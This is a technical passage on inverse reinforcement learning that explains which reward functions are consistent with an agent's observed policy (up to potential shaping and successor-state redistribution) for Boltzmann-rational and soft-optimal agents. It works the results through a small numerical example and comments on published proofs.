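An observer would also get the first column of rewards by using the best action in each state as the anchor and setting its reward to zero.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* generalises anchors so that the observer needs to know only a weighted average of the rewards in each state, not the reward for any single action. The observer chooses the weights. Putting all the weight on one action gives an ordinary anchor, while equal weights fix the plain average. The agent's own action probabilities can also serve as weights, which is useful if a separate dataset records average outcomes but not actions, such as historical data on how patients fared under standard care.

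Averaging the hard-max inversion over actions also gives a linear equation for v in each state, and the system again has one solution. Suppose the agent's recorded average reward at y is 0.761. Its average advantage there is −4.8 × 0.0082, or about −0.039, so v(y) = 0.761 + 0.039 = 0.8, which determines the rewards for both actions at y.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

Another way to pin down v is to restrict the form of the reward. Many papers assume that it depends on the state alone, so that every action in a state has the same reward. Setting r(s,a) equal to r(s,b) in the hard-max inversion cancels v(s) and leaves

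γ (E[v(s') | s,a] − E[v(s') | s,b]) = A*(s,a) − A*(s,b).

This must hold for every state and pair of actions. If the reward doesn't depend on the action, the agent's preference for one action over another must come entirely from the difference in future value between them.

Unlike an anchor, this assumption can conflict with the behaviour. A state with k actions contributes k − 1 independent equations and one unknown, so there are more equations than unknowns when each state has more than two actions. Cao and colleagues prove that a state-only reward exists for a soft-optimal agent if and only if the equations have a solution. The same test applies to a Boltzmann-rational agent, because the constant that separates its advantages from (1/β) log π(a|s) cancels.

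At s0 the equation is 0.9 × (v(x) − v(y)) = 0.18, so the test passes if v(x) − v(y) = 0.2. At x both actions end the episode and their advantages are equal, so the test passes there too. At y both actions also end the episode, which makes the left-hand side zero, but the advantages differ by 4.8, so no choice of v satisfies the equation. If the reward depended only on the state, the two actions at y would have equal Q-values and the agent would take each half the time. It takes action 1 more than 99% of the time, so no state-only reward fits its behaviour.

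The equations will almost never hold exactly with estimated probabilities, so the observer has to allow for sampling error. After 100 visits to x, the standard error of the difference between the two advantages is about 0.2, so an estimated difference of that size is no evidence against a state-only reward. After 1,000 visits to y, the estimated difference would be nearly 14 standard errors from zero.

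When the equations have no solution, Cao and colleagues suggest choosing v by least squares, which makes the reward depend on the action as little as possible in one sense. The resulting reward still reproduces the behaviour, because the reward from any v does. In the example, least squares would satisfy the equation at s0 and leave the difference of 4.8 at y unchanged.

Passing the test doesn't guarantee a unique answer. If the agent did take both actions at y equally often, and its choices at s0 stayed the same, the only remaining condition would be v(x) − v(y) = 0.2. State rewards of 1 at x and 0.8 at y would fit, as would 5 and 4.8. The reward at s0 could be anything, because the agent always starts there and never chooses whether to visit it.

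Cao and colleagues show that in a deterministic environment, a state-only reward is unique up to an added constant if and only if all states are linked. Two states are linked if some state has one action that leads to the first and another that leads to the second, or if a chain of such links connects them. In the example, x and y are linked through s0, but nothing links s0 to any other state.

These conditions matter in practice because adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a popular method that trains a classifier to tell the expert's behaviour from an imitator's, relies on them to separate the reward from v. According to Kang's analysis, this works only if the reward is state-only, transitions are deterministic, the states are suitably connected and covered by the data, and training reaches an exact equilibrium. *Deep PQR* argues that in many settings a known anchor is a more realistic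 assumption than a state-only reward with deterministic transitions. For an agent like the one in the example, which strongly prefers one of two actions that both end the episode, an anchor can make it possible to recover the true reward, which a state-only model can't do.

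## Why only potential shaping and successor-state redistribution remain

The hard-max inversion always gives a reward that reproduces the agent's behaviour, but this alone doesn't rule out some quite different reward that fits equally well. Skalse and colleagues rule it out with their Theorem 3.3. In the notation used here, the theorem is that two rewards R1 and R2 give the same Boltzmann-rational policy if and only if

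R2(s,a,s') = R1(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + D(s,a,s')

for some potential Φ that is zero at terminal states, and some D whose mean over the next state is zero for every state and action. The Φ terms are potential shaping and D is successor-state redistribution.

The result allows any number of shapings and redistributions in any order, but one of each is always enough. Each adds a term to the reward, so the order doesn't matter. The sum of two potentials is also a potential, and the sum of two terms with zero mean also has zero mean.

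The theorem compares two rewards in one finite environment, with the same transition probabilities, γ and β. It assumes the observer knows all three, as well as the exact action probabilities in every state. Skalse and Abate restate the result as their Theorem 45 and prove it slightly differently.

### Both changes preserve the policy

The Bellman optimality equation depends on the reward only through its mean over successor states, r(s,a). Redistribution does not change that mean, so Q* and the policy stay the same.

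Shaping changes the expected reward to r(s,a) + γE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s). The new optimal Q-function turns out to be Q*(s,a) − Φ(s). To check, put this guess into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation for the new reward:

r(s,a) + γE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s) + γE[max_b Q*(s',b) − Φ(s')]

= r(s,a) + γE[max_b Q*(s',b)] − Φ(s)

= Q*(s,a) − Φ(s).

The guess is the only solution to the equation. Every Q-value in state s therefore falls by the same amount, Φ(s), which leaves the softmax unchanged.

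Skalse and colleagues reach the same conclusion by adding up rewards along a trajectory s0, s1, s2 and so on. Shaping adds γΦ(s1) − Φ(s0) at the first step and γ(γΦ(s2) − Φ(s1)) at the second. The intermediate terms cancel, which leaves γ^nΦ(s_n) − Φ(s0) after n steps. The first term goes to zero as n grows, so the return of every trajectory from s0 falls by exactly Φ(s0). Shaping therefore lowers the Q-values in state s by Φ(s) under any policy, optimal or not, and leaves the advantages unchanged.

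The condition on terminal states matters if we add a constant c to every reward. Without terminal states, this is potential shaping with Φ(s) = −c/(1−γ) everywhere, as Skalse and Abate note. With terminal states, the condition rules out that potential, and a bonus for every step before the end can change behaviour by making longer episodes more attractive. Every episode in the small environment lasts two steps, so the bonus favours neither action at s0. Adding it is still potential shaping in this environment, with Φ(x) = Φ(y) = −c and Φ(s0) = −1.9c. Skalse and Abate put no terminal condition on their potentials, so their version of the theorem covers rewards that may be non-zero in every state.

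### No other change does

Now suppose that R1 and R2 give the same action probabilities in every state. The advantage formula uses only those probabilities and β, so both rewards have the same optimal advantages A*. Write V1* and V2* for their optimal state values, which may differ. The rearranged Bellman equation gives

r1(s,a) = V1*(s) + A*(s,a) − γE[V1*(s')]

r2(s,a) = V2*(s) + A*(s,a) − γE[V2*(s')].

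Subtracting the first line from the second cancels the advantage. With Φ = V1* − V2*, the result is

r2(s,a) − r1(s,a) = γE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s).

Φ is zero at terminal states because both optimal values are zero there, so it is a valid potential. It remains to deal with any dependence on the next state. Let

D(s,a,s') = R2(s,a,s') − R1(s,a,s') − γΦ(s') + Φ(s).

The previous equation means that D has mean zero over s', so D is a redistribution. That completes the proof.

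We can test the formula on two sets of rewards from the last section's table, the true expected rewards and those derived from the wrong anchor at y. The optimal values of s0, x and y are 0.9, 1 and 0.8 under the true rewards, and 0.9, 1 and 0 under the others, so Φ is 0.8 at y and zero elsewhere. By the formula, the reward for R should rise by 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and both rewards at y should fall by 0.8. In the table, the reward for R rises from 0 to 0.72, and the rewards at y fall from 0.8 to 0 and from −4 to −4.8.

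If two rewards are in the same class, the potential Φ connecting them must be V1* − V2*, because shaping lowers the optimal values by exactly Φ and redistribution doesn't affect them. The difference between the rewards therefore splits into a shaping part and a redistribution part in only one way.

An agent whose only reward was γE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s) would collect a total of −Φ(s) from state s whatever it did, so it would have no reason to prefer one action to another. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* characterises potential shaping in this way, as the rewards whose advantages are zero under every policy.

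### What the assumptions contribute

Without a common β, the two rewards could also differ by a positive factor, because only the product of β and the reward affects the policy.

Potential shaping depends on the discount factor. Moving a reward of 0.8 from y to the action that leads there means adding 0.72 to that action's reward when γ = 0.9, but 0.4 when γ = 0.5. Two observers who assumed different discount factors would therefore infer different classes of reward functions from the same action probabilities.

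The form of discounting also affects what ambiguity remains. People often seem to discount non-exponentially, which can make their preferences between two future rewards change as the rewards get closer. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) covers such agents in environments with bounded episode lengths. One is a noisy "sophisticated" agent, which takes later changes in its own preferences into account. Its policy determines the reward only up to a modified form of potential shaping rather than the ordinary one. Every potential still corresponds to some shaping reward of this modified form, which the proof constructs by working backwards from the end of the episode.

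The direct proof uses finiteness only to guarantee that each state has a best action and that the Bellman equation has a unique solution, so the argument should carry over to larger environments where both are true.

### The published proof

Skalse and colleagues use a longer argument because they also want results about Q-functions, advantages and agents that plan around a policy that isn't optimal. They rely on the fact that if we can calculate X from Y, any change to the reward that preserves Y also preserves X, so if we can also calculate Y from X, exactly the same changes preserve both.

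They start with Q_π(s,a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following a fixed policy π. Its Bellman equation rearranges to

r(s,a) = Q_π(s,a) − γE[Q_π(s',a')], with a' drawn from π.

So Q_π and r determine each other, and Q_π determines R up to redistribution. This is their Theorem 3.1, which also covers Q*.

Lemma C.1 moves from Q-functions to advantages. Suppose that R and R' have the same advantages A_π under the same policy π. Let Φ be the difference between their state values, V_π − V'_π, and shape R with it. The new Q-function is

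Q_π − Φ = A_π + V_π − (V_π − V'_π) = A_π + V'_π = Q'_π.

The shaped version of R now has the same Q-function as R', so by Theorem 3.1 the two differ only by redistribution. The potential has the same role as in the direct proof, but it comes from the values of a fixed policy instead of the optimal values.

Lemma C.2 extends the analysis to the softmax over A_π0, the advantages of a base policy π0. For a known π0, these advantages and the action probabilities determine each other, so the same changes to the reward preserve both. Theorem C.3 then covers the Boltzmann-rational agent, the case in which π0 is optimal.

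### Why the two rewards must share a base policy

The last of these steps needs some care because Lemma C.2 compares two rewards under one fixed base policy, while the optimal policies depend on the reward. The lemma would not apply if R1 and R2 had different base policies.

The conclusion can fail in that situation. Suppose a second agent in the small environment evaluates every action as if it were certain to blunder at y. Its rewards are the same as the original agent's, except that the reward for R is 4.32 instead of 0. This agent values R at 4.32 + 0.9 × (−4) = 0.72 and L at 0.9. Its Q-values at x and y equal the original agent's, so the two agents have the same action probabilities in every state.

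Yet shaping and redistribution can't turn one of these rewards into the other. The expected rewards at x and y are the same for both agents, so Φ(x) and Φ(y) would have to be zero. The reward for L is also the same, so Φ(s0) would have to be zero. If the potential is zero everywhere, neither shaping nor redistribution can account for the extra 4.32.

Two Boltzmann-rational agents can't differ in this way, because each one's most probable actions are its optimal actions. If their action probabilities match, the same actions are optimal under both R1 and R2. A policy that picks one of these actions in each state is therefore optimal for both rewards and can serve as the base policy for both, so Lemma C.2 applies.

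The imaginary second agent fails this test because its base policy takes the least probable action at y. A Boltzmann-rational agent with the same reward would value R at 4.32 + 0.72 = 5.04 and choose it over L with odds of about 63 to 1.

The essential point in Skalse and colleagues' proof of Theorem C.3 is that the Boltzmann-rational policy determines its own base policy. At the end of Lemma C.1, they briefly extend the result from A_π to A* by choosing "any optimal policy derived from" A*. They leave unstated that one such policy is optimal for both rewards, which is true because two rewards with the same A* have zero advantages for the same actions.

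The proof in Skalse and Abate's later paper follows much the same order, but its final step has no base policy. If two softmax policies are equal, their optimal advantages can differ only by a constant B(s) in each state. Under either reward, the largest optimal advantage in each state is zero, so B(s) must be zero. The two rewards therefore have the same A*, and the result follows from Lemma 112.

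| What the observer knows | Determines R up to | Skalse and colleagues | Skalse and Abate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q_π for a known policy π | redistribution | Theorem 3.1 | Lemma 108 |
| Q* | redistribution | Theorem 3.1 | Lemma 109 |
| A_π for a known policy π | redistribution and shaping | Lemma C.1 | Lemma 111 |
| A* | redistribution and shaping | Lemma C.1 | Lemma 112 |
| Boltzmann-rational policy | redistribution and shaping | Theorem C.3 | Theorem 45 |

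Lemma 110, which the table omits, concerns the soft Q-function.

Two details in Skalse and Abate's version could trip up a reader. Their whole proof of Lemma 112 is that it is analogous to Lemma 111. If that means putting an optimal policy into Lemma 111, the two rewards again need a common one. Replacing the average over π with a maximum over actions avoids this, because Φ then becomes V1* − V2*, as in the direct proof. There is also a slip in the proof of Lemma 111, where the formula for the shaped reward R3 multiplies Φ(s) by γ instead of Φ(s'). It should be

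R3(s,a,s') = R2(s,a,s') + Φ(s) − γΦ(s').

With this correction, R3 has the same Q-function as R1, as the proof requires. Neither detail affects the theorem.

### Rewards that depend on the next state

The blunder at y shows redistribution without potential shaping. Suppose one candidate reward assigns −2 when the blunder leads to t1 and −6 when it leads to t2, while another assigns −4 in both cases, and the two agree everywhere else. Both have a mean of −4 for the blunder, so the optimal values are the same and the potential that connects the candidates is zero everywhere. To get from the first candidate to the second, D subtracts 2 at t1 and adds 2 at t2.

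An agent that disliked risk might avoid the blunder more often if its reward were −2 or −6 with equal probability than if it were always −4, but a Boltzmann-rational agent would not. Skalse and colleagues note that the same applies if the reward for a single transition is itself random. The agent's behaviour depends only on the mean of that reward distribution, so nothing else about the distribution can be inferred from it.

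If we assume from the start that rewards depend only on the state and action, we rule out the first candidate and every other redistribution, so Q* determines the reward uniquely. Skalse and colleagues caution that this assumption about the agent's actual reward may not be justified.

Assuming that the reward depends only on the current state and action also restricts potential shaping, because the term γΦ(s') depends on the next state. In a deterministic environment this makes no difference, since the state and action determine s'. In a stochastic environment, shaping can produce a reward that depends on s', which the assumption excludes.

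This restriction doesn't make the expected rewards any less ambiguous. Suppose that some action led to x or y with probability 1/2 each, and that the potential were 1 at x and 0 at y. Shaping would add 0.9 to the reward when the agent arrived at x and nothing when it arrived at y. Adding the average of 0.45 in both cases would give the same behaviour, with a reward that depends only on the state and action. If rewards can depend on the next state, this is a shaping followed by a redistribution. If they can't, it is a single change,

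r(s,a) → r(s,a) + γE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s),

and it is available for every potential. Kang states the corresponding result for soft-optimal agents in this averaged form.

### When the observer sees only trajectories

An observer usually sees the agent act but does not see its policy. With unlimited data, the observer learns the probability of every trajectory. This reveals the action probabilities only in reachable states, which are those the agent can get to from a possible starting state. Skalse and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.4 that trajectories determine the reward up to potential shaping, successor-state redistribution and arbitrary changes to the rewards of unreachable transitions.

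Every possible transition from a reachable state leads to a reachable state, so the optimal values of reachable states don't depend on rewards elsewhere. We can therefore apply the direct proof to the reachable states alone.

In the example, the agent can reach every state from s0, so the observer learns as much from trajectories as from the full policy. If every episode started at x instead, the agent would never visit s0 or y. The four expected rewards in those states could be anything, and the two at x would only have to equal each other, which leaves five free numbers instead of three.

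The agent's noise helps the observer. An optimal agent starting at s0 would always choose L, so the observer would never see it at y, even though y is reachable. Skalse and colleagues show that the rewards in such a state are almost unconstrained, as long as the rewards for going there are low enough that the agent still avoids it. For example, if the reward for action 1 at y were 10, the reward for R would have to be less than −8.1 for an optimal agent to still always choose L. The Boltzmann-rational agent goes to y in about 45% of episodes, and its choices there reveal the gap of 4.8 between the two actions.

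In continuous environments, the agent may have zero probability of visiting any particular state, so reachability needs a different definition. For soft-optimal agents, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* replaces unreachable transitions with sets of transitions that the agent has zero probability of encountering, and proves that the rewards on those sets can take any values.

A reachable state can still be very hard to observe. If the blunder at y led to a further decision instead of ending the episode, the agent would face that decision in only about one episode in 270. The new state would count as reachable under the theorem, but an observer with 100 episodes would probably never see it.

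## How the proof for soft-optimal agents differs

Theorem 3.3 of Skalse and colleagues also covers soft-optimal agents, whose policies likewise determine the reward up to potential shaping and successor-state redistribution. The published proof for these agents is shorter because it doesn't require identifying the best action.

The Q-values of a soft-optimal agent solve the soft Bellman equation:

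Q_soft(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V_soft(s')], with V_soft(s) = (1/β) log Σ_b exp(β Q_soft(s,b)).

The soft Bellman equation replaces the maximum over Q-values in the Bellman optimality equation with a log-sum-exp, and is otherwise the same. When there is more than one action, the log-sum-exp is always larger than the best Q-value, but by at most (log k)/β, where k is the number of actions. The difference is largest when all the actions have the same Q-value and is close to zero when one action is far better than the rest.

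In the small environment with β = 1, state x has two actions worth 1 each, so its soft value is 1 + log 2, or 1.693. State y has only one good action, worth 0.8, and its soft value is only slightly higher, at 0.808. One step earlier, the Q-values are 1.524 for L and 0.727 for R. A soft-optimal agent with these rewards therefore chooses L with probability 0.689, compared with 0.545 for the Boltzmann-rational agent.

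These figures assume that terminal states have a value of zero, which is no longer guaranteed. A terminal state with two actions, both giving zero reward forever, would have a soft value of (log 2)/(1 − γ), or 6.93. Allowing only one action in terminal states avoids this.

Since the softmax divides exp(βQ_soft) by a sum equal to exp(βV_soft), the policy is exp(β[Q_soft − V_soft]). Taking logs gives

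(1/β) log π(a|s) = Q_soft(s,a) − V_soft(s).

Substituting this into the soft Bellman equation and replacing the unknown V_soft with a free function u, which is zero at terminal states, gives the soft inversion:

r(s,a) = u(s) + (1/β) log π(a|s) − γ E[u(s')].

### Comparing two rewards

Skalse and colleagues prove the result as Theorem C.4. They start from the fact that adding one constant to all the Q-values in a state is the only change that preserves the softmax. They then determine which changes to the reward shift the soft Q-values in this way.

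Redistribution doesn't change the soft Q-values, because the soft Bellman equation contains only the expected reward. Shaping with a potential Φ lowers every soft Q-value in state s by Φ(s). The proof is the same guess-and-check as for Q*. The function Q_soft − Φ satisfies the soft Bellman equation for the shaped reward, and that equation has only one solution.

For the converse, suppose that two rewards give the same policy. Their soft Q-values then differ by some number B(s) in each state, so that Q1(s,a) = Q2(s,a) + B(s). When B(s') is added to every Q-value in the next state, each exponential in the sum is multiplied by exp(βB(s')). This common factor comes out of the logarithm as B(s'), and the rearranged Bellman equations give

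r1(s,a) = r2(s,a) + B(s) − γ E[B(s')].

This is potential shaping with Φ = −B. Any remaining difference between R1 and R2 has mean zero over the next state, so it is redistribution.

A potential must be zero at terminal states, but the published proof includes no check that B is. B is zero there because both rewards are zero, which makes the two sets of soft Q-values equal. This holds even if terminal states have several actions and a positive soft value.

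### Building the rewards from one policy

Cao and colleagues work in the other direction, starting with a single policy that gives every action positive probability. They prove in Theorem 1 that, for any function u of the state, exactly one reward has that policy as its soft-optimal policy and u as its soft value function, and that the soft inversion gives this reward.

The main task is to show that the soft value V_soft of the constructed reward really is u. Let g(s) = β[V_soft(s) − u(s)]. Substituting the reward into the soft Bellman equation leaves

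exp(g(s)) = Σ_a π(a|s) exp(γ E[g(s') | s,a]).

The right-hand side is a weighted average whose terms all lie between exp(γg_min) and exp(γg_max), where g_min and g_max are the smallest and largest values of g. Therefore g_min ≥ γg_min and g_max ≤ γg_max. Since γ < 1, it follows that g_min ≥ 0 and g_max ≤ 0, so g is zero everywhere.

Cao and colleagues derive these two inequalities from Jensen's inequality, which compares the average of a convex function with the function of the average, but the bounds on the weighted average are enough. The proof can also be shorter, because u solves the soft Bellman equation for the constructed reward and Kang proves that this equation has only one solution.

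No other expected rewards produce the policy, because any reward that does has a soft value function, and using that function as u in the soft inversion gives back the reward. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states in one proposition that the compatible rewards are exactly those of this form.

Theorem C.4 and Theorem 1 therefore describe the same class of rewards. If two of Cao and colleagues' rewards use the functions u1 and u2, subtracting one reward from the other cancels the log-probabilities and leaves potential shaping with Φ = u1 − u2. Theorem 1 does not include redistribution because its rewards depend only on the state and action.

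### The property that both agents share

The proof of Theorem C.4 relies on taking B(s') out of the log-sum-exp. This works because adding c to every Q-value in a state adds c to the state's value, which Kang calls the shift identity. The ordinary maximum has the same property, and no other property of either rule is needed to determine which reward transformations leave the policy unchanged.

To prove this, let M be any rule that turns the Q-values in a state into a value for that state, with

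M(q + c) = M(q) + c

for every list of Q-values q and every number c. Consider an agent whose Q-values solve

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[M(Q(s',·))]

and whose policy is the softmax of βQ. Suppose that this equation has exactly one solution for each reward. Then two rewards give the same policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping and successor-state redistribution.

Redistribution doesn't change r, so it doesn't change Q. For shaping, Φ(s') can be pulled out of M just as it can be pulled out of the maximum, so the same check as for Q* shows that Q − Φ is the new solution. The softmax is therefore unchanged under both transformations.

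Conversely, if two rewards give the same policy, their Q-values differ by a constant in each state, which we can write as Q2(s,a) = Q1(s,a) − Φ(s). The shift property gives M(Q2(s',·)) = M(Q1(s',·)) − Φ(s'). Subtracting one rearranged Bellman equation from the other then gives

r2(s,a) − r1(s,a) = γE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s).

Φ is zero at terminal states, where both rewards give the same Q-values, so this is potential shaping. The remaining difference between R1 and R2 is redistribution, which completes the proof.

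The equation has exactly one solution if M also never falls when a Q-value rises. Suppose two lists q and q' differ by at most d for any action. Then q is no larger than q' + d, so M(q) is at most M(q') + d. The same argument works with the lists swapped, so M(q) and M(q') differ by at most d. Discounting by γ then makes the right-hand side of the Bellman equation a contraction.

The maximum, the log-sum-exp, the minimum and the average under any fixed policy all meet this condition. The average covers the agents in Skalse and colleagues' Lemma C.2, which plan around a known base policy. M may also vary between states, but it must be the same for both rewards. This is why the imaginary agent that expected to blunder at y, with a reward outside the original agent's class, could have the same policy as the original agent.

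An agent that averaged Q-values using its own softmax probabilities would satisfy the shift property but not the second condition. At y, lowering the blunder's Q-value from −4 to −10 would raise this average from 0.761 to almost 0.8, because the agent would then almost never blunder. Without that condition, the argument for a unique solution fails, although shaping still turns every solution for one reward into a solution for the other.

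If a rule lacks the shift property, a different transformation of the reward may leave behaviour unchanged. For example, an agent that counts only half of the best Q-value in the next state is equivalent to an ordinary agent with discount factor γ/2. Changing its reward to r(s,a) + (γ/2)E[Φ(s')] − Φ(s) would therefore leave its behaviour unchanged, while ordinary shaping with γ would change it.

### Where the published arguments part

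The lemma also explains why the two inversion formulas look different. A softmax policy gives Q(s,a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + c(s), with c(s) unknown. Applying M to both sides and subtracting cancels c(s):

Q(s,a) − M(Q(s,·)) = (1/β) log π(a|s) − M((1/β) log π(·|s)).

Adding v(s) − γE[v(s')] to this gives every expected reward in the class. The last term depends on the agent:

| Agent | State-value rule M | Term subtracted from (1/β) log π(a\|s) |
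|---|---|---|
| Soft-optimal | log-sum-exp | (1/β) log Σ_b π(b\|s) = 0 |
| Boltzmann-rational | maximum | (1/β) log max_b π(b\|s) |
| Plans around a fixed π0 | average under π0 | average of (1/β) log π(b\|s) under π0 |

The term disappears for a soft-optimal agent because probabilities sum to one. It remains for a Boltzmann-rational agent, and an observer who leaves it out infers a different reward.

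Skalse and colleagues could have handled the maximum in the same way as the log-sum-exp. Instead, they treat Q* as the Q-function of an optimal policy, so their hard-max proof has to find such a policy first:

| Step | Soft-optimal agent (Theorem C.4) | Boltzmann-rational agent (Theorem C.3) |
|---|---|---|
| First result from the shared policy | Soft Q-values differ by B(s) in each state | Both rewards have the same best actions, which supply a base policy |
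| Removing the unknown constant | B(s') comes out of the log-sum-exp | Averaging over the base policy removes it and leaves the advantages |
| Choosing the potential | Φ = −B | Φ is the difference between the two state values |
| Finishing | Expected rewards differ by shaping, so the rest is redistribution | The shaped reward has the same Q-function as the other reward, so the rest is redistribution |

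For the Boltzmann-rational agent alone, the general lemma with M as the maximum is enough. The lemma uses the value of the best action but does not require identifying that action.

### Planning for one's own randomness

The two models differ more in how the agent assumes it will act in future when it values an action. A soft-optimal agent maximises its discounted reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. In each state the bonus is 1/β times the entropy of the agent's action probabilities, −Σ_a π(a|s) log π(a|s), which is largest when all actions are equally likely.

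To see how the log-sum-exp arises from this, consider an agent choosing a distribution p over the actions in one state to maximise

Σ_a p(a) Q(s,a) − (1/β) Σ_a p(a) log p(a).

Setting the derivative to zero, with the constraint that the probabilities sum to one, gives the optimal policy, a softmax with p(a) proportional to exp(βQ(s,a)). Substituting this p back into the objective gives its maximum value, the log-sum-exp (1/β) log Σ_a exp(βQ(s,a)).

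V_soft is therefore exactly what the agent gets on average by following its own policy, including the entropy bonus. At y, its average reward is 0.761 because it sometimes blunders, and the entropy bonus of 0.047 brings the total to the planned 0.808. From s0, the average discounted reward of 0.833 and the average discounted bonus of 1.063 add up to 1.896, which is V_soft(s0).

The Boltzmann-rational agent ignores its own noise when planning, so its average return from s0 is about 0.802 instead of the planned 0.9. Choosing R too often lowers the return by 0.082, and mistakes at y lower it by another 0.016. Skalse and colleagues note that this agent's policy can also be linked to entropy regularisation one step at a time. The policy makes the best trade-off between Q* and entropy in the current state, without counting later entropy bonuses.

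The soft-optimal agent takes its own randomness into account, but the two agents still make mistakes equally often at y, and both have an average reward below the optimum.

Economists reach the soft-optimal policy without an entropy bonus. In their dynamic discrete choice models, the payoff of each action is the reward that the observer wants to recover plus a random shock that only the agent sees. The agent picks the best action given the current shocks and expects new shocks in later states. Kang proves that if the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution with mean zero and a matching scale, this gives the same Q-values and policy as the entropy bonus, so the two models cannot be told apart from observed states and actions.

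At x, for instance, such an agent expects 1.693 because it can take whichever action has the better shock when it chooses. The Boltzmann-rational policy fits a stranger model, in which the agent responds to the current shocks but never expects future ones.

### Kinks at ties

The log-sum-exp is smooth, but the maximum has a kink wherever the best actions tie, as they do at x in the example. If the reward for action 1 there rises by a small amount δ, V*(x) rises by δ and Q*(s0,L) by 0.9δ. If the reward falls by δ, neither changes, because action 2 is still worth 1. The Boltzmann-rational agent's probability of choosing L therefore has one slope for increases in this reward and another for decreases.

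For a soft-optimal agent, the slope of V_soft with respect to an action's Q-value is that action's probability. At x the slope is one half, so Q_soft(s0,L) changes by about 0.45δ in either direction. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that optimal values are differentiable in the reward whenever the weight on entropy is positive.

With the maximum, methods that improve a candidate reward by following a gradient need a rule for choosing a slope at a tie, here a number between 0 and 0.9. A method that starts with a reward of zero everywhere starts with a tie in every state with more than one action, though exact ties may be rare among arbitrary rewards.

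Away from ties, the maximum does not depend on the values of inferior actions, so making the blunder slightly less bad would not affect the Boltzmann-rational agent's choice at s0. But it would make a soft-optimal agent slightly more likely to choose R.

### The rewards with zero value

With the free function set to zero, the soft inversion gives (1/β) log π(a|s), while the hard-max inversion gives the optimal advantage, (1/β) log [π(a|s)/max_b π(b|s)]. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) prove in Lemma 1 of *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that, for β = 1, the log-probability reward belongs to the soft-optimal class. This reward differs from the true reward by a shaping term whose potential is the true soft value function.

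All the log-probability rewards are negative, yet every state has a soft value of zero. At x, each action has a reward of log(1/2), or −0.693, and the entropy bonus of 0.693 cancels it. A Boltzmann-rational agent has no entropy bonus to offset a negative reward, so its best action must have a reward of zero for the state's value to be zero.

van der Laan and colleagues use the log-probabilities to estimate differences in value between policies, with valid confidence intervals. Their theory requires the quantity of interest to depend smoothly on the observed policy. The hard-max version contains max_b π(b|s), which has a kink when two actions are equally likely, so at a tie the theory would not carry over as it stands.

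An older form of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning makes the probability of a trajectory proportional to the exponential of its total reward, adjusted for random transitions. Cao and colleagues observe that this implicitly makes the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its immediate reward, as if the agent ignored the future. Because the value function can be chosen freely, some reward of this kind still fits any soft-optimal agent.

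Both models determine the reward up to the same transformations, but they don't assign the same rewards to a given policy. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) therefore defines a separate set of compatible rewards for each model. The two zero-value rewards differ by −(1/β) log max_b π(b|s), which depends on the state but not the action. Potential shaping usually can't produce this difference, because it also adds the discounted potential of the next state, which normally depends on the action. The expected rewards in the two classes are therefore like parallel planes, with no reward in common unless the classes coincide.

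## What goes wrong when the soft inversion is applied to this agent

Suppose an observer mistakes a Boltzmann-rational agent for a soft-optimal one and recovers its reward with the soft inversion. To isolate the effect of the mistake, use the same state values in both inversions, so that u = v. Subtracting the hard-max inversion from the soft one then cancels everything except the largest action probability:

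r_soft(s,a) − r_hard(s,a) = (1/β) log max_b π(b|s).

The logarithm of a probability below one is negative, so the soft inversion gives every action in a state a lower reward, and lowers them all by the same amount. Call this amount the penalty:

p(s) = −(1/β) log max_b π(b|s).

The penalty is close to zero where the agent nearly always takes the same action. It is largest, at (1/β) log k, where all k actions are equally likely. In the example it is 0.607 at s0, 0.693 at x and 0.008 at y.

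The penalty arises because a soft-optimal agent values randomness in its own later actions. The log-sum-exp of a state's Q-values exceeds the largest of them by p(s), so the rewards in that state must be lower by p(s) to give the state the same value. For x to have a value of only 1 to a soft-optimal agent, each action there must have a reward of 0.307.

### The reversed choice at s0

With u = 0 everywhere, the soft inversion gives log π as the reward, which reproduces the observed policy as long as the planner also uses the soft Bellman equation. But someone who wants the best policy for the inferred reward may well plan with the ordinary maximum, which has no entropy bonus to offset the penalty. State x is then worth −0.6931 and state y −0.0082, so the values at s0 are

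Q(s0,L) = −0.6072 + 0.9 × (−0.6931) = −1.231

Q(s0,R) = −0.7872 + 0.9 × (−0.0082) = −0.795.

Under the inferred reward, R now looks better than L by 0.436, when L is really better by 0.18. A planner using this reward goes to y and collects 0.72 instead of 0.9. The inferred reward makes L a mistake even though the agent took L more often than R.

A different u can't repair this, because changing u is potential shaping and leaves the gap of 0.436 as it is. Even correct anchors don't help. Give the observer the true rewards for L and for action 1 at x and y, from which the hard-max inversion recovered all the others. The soft inversion gets one of the other three wrong:

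| State | Action | True expected reward | log π as reward | Soft inversion with correct anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | L | 0 | −0.607 | 0 |
| s0 | R | 0 | −0.787 | 0.616 |
| x | 1 or 2 | 1 | −0.693 | 1 |
| y | 1 | 0.8 | −0.008 | 0.8 |
| y | 2 | −4 | −4.808 | −4 |
| Optimal Q-value of L | | 0.9 | −1.231 | 0.9 |
| Optimal Q-value of R | | 0.72 | −0.795 | 1.336 |

A soft-optimal agent with the true rewards would choose L with probability 0.689, partly because x offers two good actions. The observed probability is only 0.545. The observer is sure that the agent values having two good actions, so it attributes the lower probability to an extra reward of 0.616 for R.

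A planner that optimises the soft reward gives up true reward only when this reduces its penalties by at least as much, so its loss is at most the difference in total discounted penalty between the truly optimal policy and the one it picks. That difference can't exceed (log k)/(β(1 − γ)). In the example, the planner reduces its penalties by 0.616 and loses 0.18 in true reward.

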